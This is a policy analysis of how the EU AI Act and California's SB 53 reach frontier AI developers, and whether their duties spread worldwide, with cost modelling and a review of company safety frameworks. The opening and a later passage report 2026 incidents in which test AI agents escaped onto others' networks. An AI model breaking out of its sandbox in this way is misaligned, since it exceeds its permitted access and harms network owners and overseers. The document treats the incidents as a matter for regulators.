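The Commission's better argument is about the precautions taken before the escape. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. By then, the Commission had asked both companies for information. A provider that must manage the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control from development onwards could reasonably expect that it must keep its test models away from other people's networks.

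Whether this argument succeeds depends on whether and when each model reached the European market. If a model was already on sale in Europe when the test took place, Article 2(8) offers little protection, because the exclusion ends when the company places the model on the market. The same may be true of a new version from the same large pre-training run, since the Commission treats such versions as one model. If the model reached Europe only after the incident, the AI Office could examine whether the company had dealt with the failure before launch. If the company never released the model there, Scannell's reading is more convincing.

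*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 amended the Act but left the unclear wording of the testing exclusion unchanged. The European Commission can publish its interpretation, but only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

### What California can require outside California

California's SB 53 applies before any sale to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above its compute threshold, and some of its duties cover internal use. The state can regulate much of what OpenAI and Anthropic do because they do it in California. It can therefore regulate an unreleased model that the EU may be unable to reach, though its law requires less than the EU's.

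The limits on California come mainly from the US Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not interfere with that trade too much, even if Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Its central rule is that a state may not favour its own businesses over competitors from other states.

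In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a Californian law that banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so most of the farmers who would have to rebuild their barns were in other states. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. They did not claim that the law favoured Californian farmers.

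All nine justices rejected such a general rule. Many state laws affect businesses elsewhere, and companies that choose to sell in a state normally have to follow its rules. The producers also argued that the burden on trade between states clearly outweighed any benefit to Californians. They lost that argument by five votes to four, but most of the justices accepted that a court can weigh burdens and benefits in some cases.

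A developer might train a frontier model in Texas and sell access to Californians. After *Ross*, it would have difficulty arguing that California cannot require it to disclose how it manages risk in Texas. SB 53 treats Californian and Texan developers alike, and publishing a safety framework costs a company with more than $500m in revenue a much smaller share of its sales than rebuilding barns costs a pig farmer. The Texan company could still ask a court to weigh the burden of complying with several states' rules at once.

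California would have a weaker case if the Texan developer had no customers, staff or computers in the state. The wording of SB 53 seems to cover such a company, because its definition of a developer does not mention California. But *Ross* left in place an older objection to state laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere by people with no connection to the state. A Californian court would also need some link with the company before it could hear a case against it. TLB notes that many states have rules on how far their statutes reach. Californian courts presume that a statute does not cover conduct outside the state unless the legislature made clear that it does, so they would probably read SB 53 as requiring a connection to California.

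*Ross* protects state laws only while Congress has not acted. If Congress passed a law overriding state rules on frontier models, California could no longer enforce SB 53, even against a laboratory in San Francisco.

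## When does a company apply one market's rules everywhere?

California has led the other American states on car-exhaust standards since the early 1970s, and few carmakers can afford to stop selling there. A company that has designed a cleaner car for California may find it cheaper to build that car for every state than to run two production lines. In *Trading up*, Vogel (1995) called the upward spread of standards through trade the California effect. In his example, other states tightened their limits to match California's, although many people had feared that free trade would start a race to the bottom, with governments relaxing their rules to attract business.

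Bradford applied the idea to the world market, but she thought earlier scholars had relied too much on market size. The United States also has a huge market, yet it exports fewer of its rules than the EU does. Bradford (2021), in the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions, all of which have to hold:

- The market is so large that companies can rarely afford to give it up.
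- The government has the regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and institutions, to write rules and enforce them.
- It chooses to make those rules strict.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas investors can take their money to another country.
- Companies find it too difficult or expensive to follow the rules in one market only, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

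Non-divisibility matters most in her theory because it explains why a company follows some European rules worldwide and others only in Europe. Sometimes the reason is legal: two global companies can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so the strictest competition authority decides for everyone. Sometimes it is technical, because the way a service is built makes it hard to treat European users' data differently. In other cases, a company could make two versions but would lose the savings of mass production. Some companies that could easily split their products choose not to, because they want one global brand or don't want to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better treatment.

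A company can usually make a separate version of its product for one market if it is willing to pay enough, so whether it applies that market's rules everywhere depends a lot on how much the separate version would cost.

### What researchers expected in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung treat divisibility as a comparison of profits. A company that keeps selling in the EU compares what it would earn outside it from its European product with what it would earn from a separate one. The European product may sell less well or cost more to run, but a separate product means paying twice for some of the development, maintenance and paperwork. The fixed cost of complying in Europe doesn't affect the comparison, because the company pays it either way.

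The cost of making a separate version for one market depends on how early in development the two versions must split. Siegmann and Anderljung call this split forking. A rule on training data may require an early fork, with two models trained from the start. A late fork may require only a change of settings. For example, Tesla complied with a 2018 revision of European rules on driver assistance by reducing Autopilot's functions in Europe through a software update, and it left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

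Siegmann and Anderljung used this framework to forecast how far the rules in the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act would spread. They thought medical device manufacturers were likely to follow the EU's AI rules worldwide, because they usually design one device for all markets and would have to repeat expensive safety studies for a second. They thought credit scoring companies were unlikely to do the same, since most are national or regional. They considered the draft's requirements on documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity reasonably likely to spread. They thought the same of the rules on training data, unless those rules forced companies to train on European data, in which case companies would need separate models anyway.

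Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, was more sceptical. It argued that a company can vary software more easily than physical products made on a conveyor belt. A developer of hiring software might build a different model for each client and follow the EU's rules only for European clients. LinkedIn would find that much harder, because its algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users.

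The two studies disagreed about whether companies would follow the draft's chatbot rule outside Europe. The rule required companies to tell people when they were talking to a machine. Brookings expected most websites to show the notice to everyone, because it costs almost nothing. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that showing it only to Europeans also costs almost nothing. They expected companies to show it elsewhere only if customers came to see it as a sign of honesty.

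Neither study could cover the chapter on general-purpose models, because EU governments were still arguing about whether the law should include one. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the member states' negotiations, proposed exempting general-purpose systems unless their developers intended them for high-risk uses. In May 2022, France proposed that developers meet some of the high-risk requirements if their customers might use a system for those purposes. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a Brussels effect was likely for some of these models if the law covered them, the market for high-risk uses grew, and compliance required changes to the early stages of training.

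They also thought developers could avoid the rules by forbidding high-risk uses. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 already banned applications that helped decide who got credit, a job or housing. Under the final Act, a developer can't avoid the systemic-risk duties for models by banning uses such as sorting CVs. Many of these new duties also concern how a developer tests and protects its model, which is harder to confine to Europe than a notice on a chatbot.

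### Comply everywhere, split or leave

A short calculation can describe the company's choice. Let *E* be its yearly revenue in the regulated market, here Europe, and *W* its revenue everywhere else. Complying has a fixed cost *F*, such as testing, that does not depend on the number of customers. Wherever the company follows the rule, it also loses a share *v* of its revenue, perhaps because the product becomes slower or less useful. A separate version for the rest of the world costs *D*.

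| Choice | Revenue after these costs |
|---|---|
| Follow the rule everywhere | (E + W)(1 − v) − F |
| Split the product | E(1 − v) + W − F − D |
| Leave Europe | W |

Following the rule everywhere beats splitting when

*vW < D*

In other words, the company sells one product if the revenue it would lose outside Europe is less than the cost of a second version. Staying in Europe beats leaving when

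*E(1 − v) − F > the smaller of vW and D*

because a company that stays will choose the cheaper way of dealing with its other customers.

The size of the European market matters only for the second condition, because a large market gives the company a reason to stay. Once it has decided to stay, only its business elsewhere affects whether it follows different rules in different markets. If nothing else changes, a European rule is therefore less likely to spread as a company's sales outside Europe grow.

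In this invented example, a developer earns $4bn a year in Europe and $16bn elsewhere, pays $50m to comply with a European rule, and loses 0.5% of its revenue wherever it follows the rule. Following it outside Europe would cost 0.5% of $16bn, or $80m a year. The table shows the result if a separate version requires a second training run costing $300m, and if it requires only a $10m filter that treats European users differently.

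| | Second training run (D = $300m) | Regional filter (D = $10m) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule everywhere | $19.85bn | $19.85bn |
| Split the product | $19.63bn | $19.92bn |
| Leave Europe | $16bn | $16bn |
| Best choice | Follow everywhere | Split |
| Leaves if European revenue is below | $131m | $60m |

If splitting requires the expensive second training run, the developer follows the rule everywhere and is $220m better off than if it split. If the cheap filter is enough, it splits and is better off by $70m. In both cases, its European revenue would have to fall by about 97% or more before it left. Costs of this size would be unlikely to drive a large developer out of Europe, but they could easily deter a small one.

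The cheap filter also makes the developer slightly more willing to stay in the European market, since it can serve Europe without changing its product for anyone else. A government that only wants to protect its own residents without losing access to the product might therefore welcome a rule that companies can easily follow in its market alone, while a government that hopes to set a world standard would prefer a rule that companies can't easily limit to one market.

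The result depends heavily on *v*, which is hard to estimate. With a $300m training run, the developer would split only once following the rule everywhere cost more than 1.9% of revenue. With the $10m filter, the threshold falls to about 0.06%. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost about $4.6m to train in 2020. At that price, a developer with $16bn of sales outside Europe would train a second model to avoid losing even 0.03% of them. Frontier models now cost far more to train, so developers have a much stronger reason to keep a single model.

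*v* can also be negative. Customers often can't judge for themselves whether an AI system is safe or fair, so some may prefer one that meets European rules. If compliance attracts more customers elsewhere than it drives away, the company will follow the rule everywhere, even if a separate version costs nothing.

The calculation treats revenue as profit. If the developer spent half its revenue on running its models and serving customers, the levels at which it would leave Europe would roughly double, to about $263m and $121m. The calculation also compares one year's revenue with the one-off costs of a training run, although customers might use the resulting model for longer than a year or for only a few months. It leaves out a fourth choice, launching later in Europe than elsewhere.

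### Which duties can a developer keep in Europe?

A developer can hardly limit the duty to secure a model's weights to one market. If it runs the same model in Dublin and Chicago, a thief who copies the weights from a badly guarded server in Chicago has stolen the European model too. The developer has to guard every copy or train a different model for Europe.

Tests for dangerous abilities are nearly as hard to divide by market. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon in Europe, it can also do so in the United States, so the developer needs to test for this only once. Adding a filter for European users would not exempt the developer from testing, because under the Code of Practice testers work on a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible.

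The timing of the tests is easier to divide between markets. The developer must finish its full assessment by the day it launches in Europe, but it could launch in America two months earlier. Americans would then use a model that nobody had finished testing to the European standard. They would benefit from the results only if the developer also acted on them in America.

The developer can also limit its response to Europe. If a test shows that the model is good at breaking into computer networks, the developer could block such requests from European users and answer them elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that fear of American liability could discourage this, since a court could ask after an accident why the company had ignored a danger it had already found in Europe. But they add that the same fear might lead some companies to keep their European products and risk teams separate,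 so that a fault found in Europe would not apply to the rest of the business. American liability law could then reduce the effect abroad of a law that makes companies look for risks.

Training data requires the earliest split between versions, because a developer can't easily remove a novel from a model already trained on it. If the developer must respect an author's opt-out in Europe but wants to sell a model trained on the book elsewhere, the straightforward way is to train two models. On the invented figures, it would train a single model without the book unless leaving out all such works cost it more than 1.9% of its revenue outside Europe. The loss could be that large if newspapers and books improve the model a great deal. The developer might also avoid the choice by arguing that the Act does not require it to respect opt-outs when it trains in America.

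A developer can fine-tune one base model in two ways, for example so that the European version refuses more requests, which is cheaper than training a separate model for each market. But testing, documenting and updating both versions adds to the cost of the fine-tuning. The duties on weights and dangerous abilities still apply to the shared base model.

By contrast, the developer can easily keep a confidential document in Europe, sending its Model Report and incident reports to the AI Office and nothing to the US government. But an American publisher can read the public summary of a model's training content online as easily as a Danish one can. Public information like this reaches other countries even if the company changes nothing outside Europe.

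The procedures behind the documents may spread too. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system for the high-risk systems in the 2021 draft would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Siegmann and Anderljung inferred that this cost was mainly fixed and that companies would often run one risk management system worldwide. A frontier developer likewise has little reason to maintain two committees to decide whether the same model is safe.

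Features that users see are the easiest to vary by country. A website can estimate a visitor's country from their IP address and show a notice, block a request or switch off a tool. Brookings noted that many phone apps already come in different versions for different countries, so one country's rules may put no pressure on their makers to change the versions offered elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung argue more generally that a company that already maintains separate products has paid part of the cost of splitting them.

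Some safeguards also cost more as use increases. A developer might run a second model to check every message for signs of misuse, and more messages require more computing power. A company also needs more human reviewers as its number of users grows. A 2021 report put Facebook's content moderators at between 15,000 and 35,000. A developer that pays for such checks in Europe has to pay more for each customer it covers elsewhere, which gives it a reason to apply them only in Europe.

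The European duties on security, testing and training data are therefore the most likely to protect people elsewhere. A developer can meet most of the others at little cost by treating its European customers differently.

### Do Bradford's other conditions hold?

The EU, with about 450 million consumers, is probably a large enough market. Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of the world AI market at 15% or more. Their estimates were about 20% based on AI spending, 22% based on the EU's share of the software market and 15% based on its share of the world economy. These estimates are from 2021 and 2022 and cover all kinds of AI, so the EU's share of a frontier developer's sales could be quite different. But in the invented example, even a developer with 5% of its sales in Europe would stay.

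A large market is not enough to spread its rules abroad if companies sell only at home. Siegmann and Anderljung compare chemicals, where global companies carried the EU's rules abroad, with metals, where mostly regional companies did not. Frontier developers are more like the chemical companies, since they sell the same few models around the world.

The small number of frontier developers could also help one market's rules spread. A company that weakens its product everywhere to comply with EU rules may lose customers outside Europe to rivals that don't. It would lose fewer if every leading company made the same change, because customers would have no better product to switch to. Google and Facebook, for instance, both applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide. A capable rival with little business in Europe would increase the number of customers a company loses by complying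 worldwide.

Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. A developer can stay in Europe and ignore the rule if it expects to escape punishment. In the example, following the rule everywhere costs $150m in total, while the maximum fine, at 3% of worldwide turnover, is $600m. The developer would expect to save money by breaking the rule if it thought the chance of that fine was less than one in four. If it could comply in Europe alone with the cheap filter, at a total cost of $80m, breaking the rule would save money only if the chance was below about 13%. These calculations leave out bad publicity and the AI Office's power to restrict a model's sale.

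European enforcement has been uneven. Siegmann and Anderljung cite research on toys, where American and European standards were similar but European authorities recalled ten times as many Chinese toys as American authorities did. They also cite a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which found that 98% of major privacy cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. Ireland was responsible for many of them because the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters there. The 2021 draft of the AI Act also relied on national authorities, with an estimated one to 25 extra staff in each country. The final Act gives enforcement for general-purpose models to the AI Office, so one slow country can't delay every case.

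The EU's rules must also be stricter in some way than rules elsewhere, or applying them abroad would change nothing. They are stricter on copyright, outside evaluation before launch, and the detail that developers must report. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung expected American rules to be laxer than the EU's. But California now requires safety frameworks too, and the more American states require, the less of what companies do in the US can be attributed to a Brussels effect.

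Bradford's condition that the targets of regulation can't move away holds for users but less clearly for models. Users will not leave Europe to get a better chatbot, although some might use software that hides their location. A laboratory can't avoid the duties by moving abroad, because they depend on where it sells its models. But a developer can withhold a model from Europe far more easily than a carmaker can close its European factories and dealerships. Siegmann and Anderljung expected European consumers to stay but warned that suppliers might serve other markets first. A developer that withholds only one model can keep selling its older ones in Europe and lose much less than the $4bn in the example.

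Bradford considers it certain that the stricter regulator prevails when these conditions hold. That claim is too strong for frontier models, because a developer can easily limit compliance with some duties to one market but can hardly do so with others. The same law could change how a developer protects its models worldwide without affecting what its American users see.

### Websites, cars and factories

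Evidence on how companies responded to earlier rules is mixed. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. It lets Europeans ask a company to delete their data or hand it over in a form they can take elsewhere. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, a 2019 Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin found that 58% of popular websites offered both rights to users in the United States.

This is striking because a website can fairly easily limit the two rights to one market. It could reject requests from Americans, and 42% of the sites did not offer them both rights. The sites that did may have found one system simpler or feared looking unfair. But California passed its own privacy law in 2018, with similar rights, so some sites may have been preparing for that, and the percentage alone can't show how many were.

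A PwC survey estimated that 68% of American companies expected to spend between $1m and $10m on complying with the GDPR, and that another 9% expected to spend more. American companies clearly took the European market seriously, but they could have spent all the money on their European customers. For AI, the privacy case is most relevant to features that users see. It suggests that companies sometimes extend a cheap feature to everyone even if they could restrict it to Europe, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept a less capable model.

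Cars are closer to frontier models in that both cost a great deal to develop before the first sale. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) uses a large sample of countries to study emission standards in the developing world. Countries tended to have stricter standards if they exported more cars and parts to places with strict standards, or if they had more foreign investment in their car industries.

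The study measured governments' rules, not the cars that companies built, so it supports the California effect only indirectly. The correlation could also have other explanations, such as public anger about smog. Cleaner exhaust requires extra equipment in every car, whereas a developer can copy a tested model for almost nothing. Testing standards should therefore spread more easily in AI than exhaust standards do among cars.

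Other research found little sign of a California effect outside the car industry. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined the cost of reducing pollution in each American state from 1977 to 1994 to see whether other states followed California's lead on pollution in general. They found that California's influence was minor at best.

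Divisibility is a plausible explanation. Pollution rules often apply to a factory, and a company can install better filters at its plant in California without changing the one in Texas. Bradford notes that some scholars think the California effect is largely limited to rules on products, rather than rules on how companies make them, though she believes it reaches further. Rules on testing and security cover how developers make models, but the findings on factories may not apply to them, because one training run may supply the whole world. A developer that wanted to test or guard its model less carefully in Texas would first have to train a separate model for that market.

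## Have developers changed what they do worldwide?

Suppose a developer started paying outside experts to test its models in September 2025, a month after the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. This would be evidence of a de facto Brussels effect only if the developer also relied on the tests when selling outside Europe and would not have hired the experts without the European rule. The second condition is hard to establish, because most leading developers had safety policies before the EU duties or California's SB 53 applied. Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a change could equally be a response to the California law.

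### Who signed the Code of Practice

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed all three chapters of the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that chapter but said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Meta did not sign any chapter. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list.

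Companies had practical reasons to sign the EU code of practice. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Anthropic said it signed because the Code advanced principles of transparency, safety and accountability that it had long supported.

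Signing the Code is a promise about complying with a European law, so it does not show that a company changed anything elsewhere. A company that refuses to sign may still have a safety policy. Meta issued version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in the same month that Kaplan rejected the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

### Practices older than the laws

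Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before EU negotiators had agreed on any duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three were early versions of the safety frameworks that the Code and SB 53 now require.

At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists 12 companies that had published a policy by December 2025. All 12 had made the Seoul promise, so eight of the 20 were missing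 from the list. One of the eight was China's Z.ai, which had joined under its earlier name, Zhipu.

Much of what the Code requires therefore had a precedent. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared a draft of the safety chapter with companies' existing documents. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures, though it did not claim that those companies would comply.

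Developers' existing practices have shaped some American state laws. In a passage of SB 53 reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), California's legislators found that major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many rivals already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that, across the American states in general, modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed.

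However, developers can respond to a law before its deadline. Experts drafted the Code from autumn 2024 to July 2025, and developers who commented on the drafts knew roughly what was coming when they revised their frameworks in 2025. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, when the Seoul promise was due, and a new version on 20 August, about three weeks after it signed the safety chapter. The promise probably explains the draft, and the Code may explain the later version, though the dates alone can't prove it.

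### Documents written for the law

Two developers have said outright that they wrote a document because of the new laws. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said its Frontier Compliance Framework was its way of meeting SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", but that much of the framework had evolved from practices it had followed for years.

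OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The document is both the framework California requires and the public summary the Code calls for, and it combines the two sets of rules in places. For example, its definition of loss of control includes the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, as in the Code, and conduct by a model that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, as in SB 53. OpenAI also promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, California's deadline.

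The clearest sign of European influence is the treatment of harmful manipulation, which the Code covers and California's law does not. Critics cited in Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* pointed out that OpenAI had removed manipulation from the risk categories of its voluntary framework in April 2025. OpenAI's 2026 compliance document includes it again. Similarly, Anthropic's compliance framework covers harmful manipulation, but the thresholds in its voluntary policy do not, according to the Anthropic Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026.

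Neither company limits this part of its framework to models or users in Europe, so on paper the European rule has had a worldwide effect. But the change at OpenAI is small. The company does not yet estimate the severity and probability of harm from manipulation, as it does for the Code's other three risks, and has set no risk tiers for it. It calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release often works better than testing before. OpenAI had already been publishing reports since 2024 on influence operations it found among its users. The Code put manipulation back into an official document but may not have changed what OpenAI's staff do.

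OpenAI has also limited some duties to Europe. It promises to update a Model Report when the case for a model's safety weakens, but only for models subject to the AI Act. Its American company is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland is the provider in the EU, and its directors oversee systemic risk for European purposes. Dividing legal responsibility this way is cheap and does not require a second version of the model.

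### Google's single framework

Google has kept one framework for all purposes. In version 3.0, released in September 2025, seven weeks after the EU's duties took effect, it added harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, followed in April 2026. Its overview attributes the company's approach to early and evolving research and does not name a law.

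Some of the changes nevertheless resemble the Code's requirements. For models with dangerous abilities that people could misuse, earlier versions recommended Security Level 2 on a scale by the research organisation RAND. Version 3.1 adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-government attackers, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Code's minimum standard covers the same two groups. The new version also has a separate step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which the Code requires too.

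If Google carries out the security measures, they protect people everywhere, but Google may not have adopted them because of the Code. According to the review, AI companies increasingly see insiders as a serious threat, so Google might have tightened its security anyway. The framework also lets Google accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similarly capable models, so the standard depends partly on competitors, some of which have not signed the Code.

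### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

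SB 53 had been in force for almost two months but did not prevent this. Anthropic had chosen its new compliance framework as the one California could enforce, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it as long as it published its reasons within 30 days.

For models it sells in Europe, Anthropic is still bound by its promise under the Code not to proceed if it finds the risks unacceptable. But outsiders can't easily tell whether that promise would ever stop a release Anthropic wanted to make.

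In December, Anthropic praised SB 53 because it would ensure that developers could not "quietly" abandon their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Two months later, Anthropic publicly abandoned one of its own commitments. Supporters of disclosure laws could say that such laws are only meant to make these changes public, so that customers and legislators can react. However, Anthropic had published earlier revisions to its commitments before any law required it to, so it might have disclosed this one without SB 53.

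Under its revised policy, Anthropic promises less about what it will do if its risks are too high, but it discloses more about them. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it considers its current models safe enough to keep developing and deploying, and it lets outsiders review the reports. California requires less disclosure than this, and the Code lets developers keep most of the equivalent information confidential.

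A developer can make such changes more easily with two documents, because it can put what the law requires in one and its more ambitious promises in the other, then weaken the second without violating its legal framework. The review of Google's framework argues that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need separate documents. If Google uses its single framework to comply with SB 53, California can hold it to promises that go beyond the legal minimum, which might also make Google more cautious about what it promises.

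### Evidence that regulators have and the public lacks

Developers used outside testers well before the law required it. Anthropic has worked with the British and American governments' AI institutes and with METR, and OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* mentions a network of outside experts that has tested the company's models for years. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, said in August 2025 that its members used outside assessments "where appropriate".

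Under the Code, according to METR (2026), signatories should also bring evaluators back at least every six months for their most capable models. Yet in its public framework OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input, and Google writes that it will involve others "where required or appropriate". They might have made firmer promises in the confidential documents they send to the AI Office. The public documents do not show whether the companies now give evaluators more time with each model, which would also benefit customers in America.

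Incident reports are even less visible, because developers send them to regulators, not to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed the break-ins of summer 2026, but those disclosures do not show how many other incidents they reported privately, or whether either company would have kept quiet without the law.

Published training-content summaries, by contrast, are easy to check. The duty to publish one took effect in August 2025, but Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of the research group Open Future found that some companies had offered only a paragraph or two about their data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, written before the Commission could impose fines, judged that this fell far short of what the law requires. The companies were apparently taking advantage of the year without enforcement. A rule that changed so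 little in Europe is unlikely to have changed much elsewhere. The summaries could still improve now that the Commission can punish companies for poor ones.

Whistleblowers' protection depends on where they work. METR notes that SB 53 covers employees based in California, while people whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable rights under a European directive. A safety researcher in Seattle or London gets the same protection only if the company chooses to extend it. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, but an internal reporting channel does not give them a right to sue.

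### What it means to cite the AI Act

In July 2026, the Thomson Reuters Foundation published a study of 2,973 companies that seemed to show a much wider Brussels effect. It found that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*.

The 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act:

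2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

About 96 companies outside the EU therefore cited the Act, or roughly 3% of the sample. About 34 of them (35%) were American. The foundation described the effect as visible and significant but "not yet broad-based".

Hajdari's article claims that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but a company can be bound by it wherever it is headquartered. A New York bank, for example, may cite the Act because it has to comply when it serves customers in Paris, and may apply different rules at home. The study also covers many industries, and most of the companies in it use AI rather than develop frontier models, so it provides little evidence about the duties that apply to OpenAI or Google.

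Citing a law is also much easier than changing how a company works. The data come from public disclosures and companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Companies that cited the Act often had an AI strategy and board oversight, and those outside the EU did better on this than those inside. But only 12.4% of all the companies required a human to review individual AI decisions. Thomson Reuters reported from the same data project that 72% conducted no AI impact assessments. Companies that already had good governance may also be more likely to cite the Act, in which case the Act did not cause that governance.

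A better study would compare the same companies before and after the Act, and separate what they do in Europe from what they do elsewhere. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article about the findings, argues that global companies may find it too complex and expensive to run separate governance systems. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

### Scoring frameworks and scoring compliance

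*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

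Many commitments were too vague to enforce. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a measure as serious as pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. California's rule on publishing changes could at least let readers see what a company altered and judge its reasons.

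These scores are a useful baseline from just before SB 53 took effect, but they do not measure compliance because Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies wrote. A developer might test its models thoroughly despite having a vague framework, or ignore an excellent one. Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, expected the Code to have a significant effect by mid-2026, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a record of his talk. Scoring the 2026 documents the same way would show whether companies now make firmer promises, but not whether companies keep them.

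To score compliance, an outsider would have to see test results, security arrangements and records of decisions. Brundage et al. (2026) conclude that outsiders lack reliable ways to check whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should help outsiders judge developers' procedures, but not the safety of the models themselves.

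### Which duties have had a worldwide effect?

The table applies the test to each duty, using public evidence. "Worldwide" means that a change applies beyond the market whose law requires it.

| Duty | What changed after the laws took effect | Worldwide effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic and OpenAI wrote new documents and named the laws as their reason; both already had voluntary frameworks | Yes, but modest, and due to California as much as to the EU |
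| Assess harmful manipulation | OpenAI and Anthropic cover it in their compliance frameworks, Google in its only framework | Yes on paper, probably because of the EU; little sign of new testing at OpenAI |
| Protect model weights | Google raised its written standard to one close to the Code's | Probably, if Google meets the standard; the cause is uncertain |
| Publish model reports | Existing system cards already covered much of this | Little visible change |
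| Update Model Reports | OpenAI promises this for models subject to the AI Act | No sign of one outside that group |
| Summarise training content | Some companies published very little, at least before enforcement | None visible |
| Protect whistleblowers | New rights for staff in California | None from the law itself |
| Use outside evaluators | Public promises remain vague | Cannot be judged |
| Report incidents | Most reports are confidential | Cannot be judged |

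The duties that cost companies least to apply everywhere have spread furthest, and most of the visible changes are in what companies write. A worldwide effect would matter most in testing and security, which developers can hardly limit to one market. Outside the companies, the AI Office is best placed to detect such an effect, because it can compare the Model Reports that signatories have sent since August 2025 and ask what each developer did before.

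## Do developers delay or withhold models instead?

In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, which for a time ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of ability. Americans could use the model in Anthropic's web app immediately, but people in the EU had to wait 71 days. European software firms got access through the API on the same day as Americans.

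Developers therefore have more options than complying everywhere, splitting the product or leaving the market. They can also keep all or part of a product from Europeans for a while, or withhold only part of it, and the effect on a rule meant to spread abroad depends on how they do this.

A delay means Europeans get the product later. The rule also changes what customers elsewhere get if the developer spends the extra weeks changing the product and then sells the new version everywhere, but not if it spends them on paperwork or changes only the European version.

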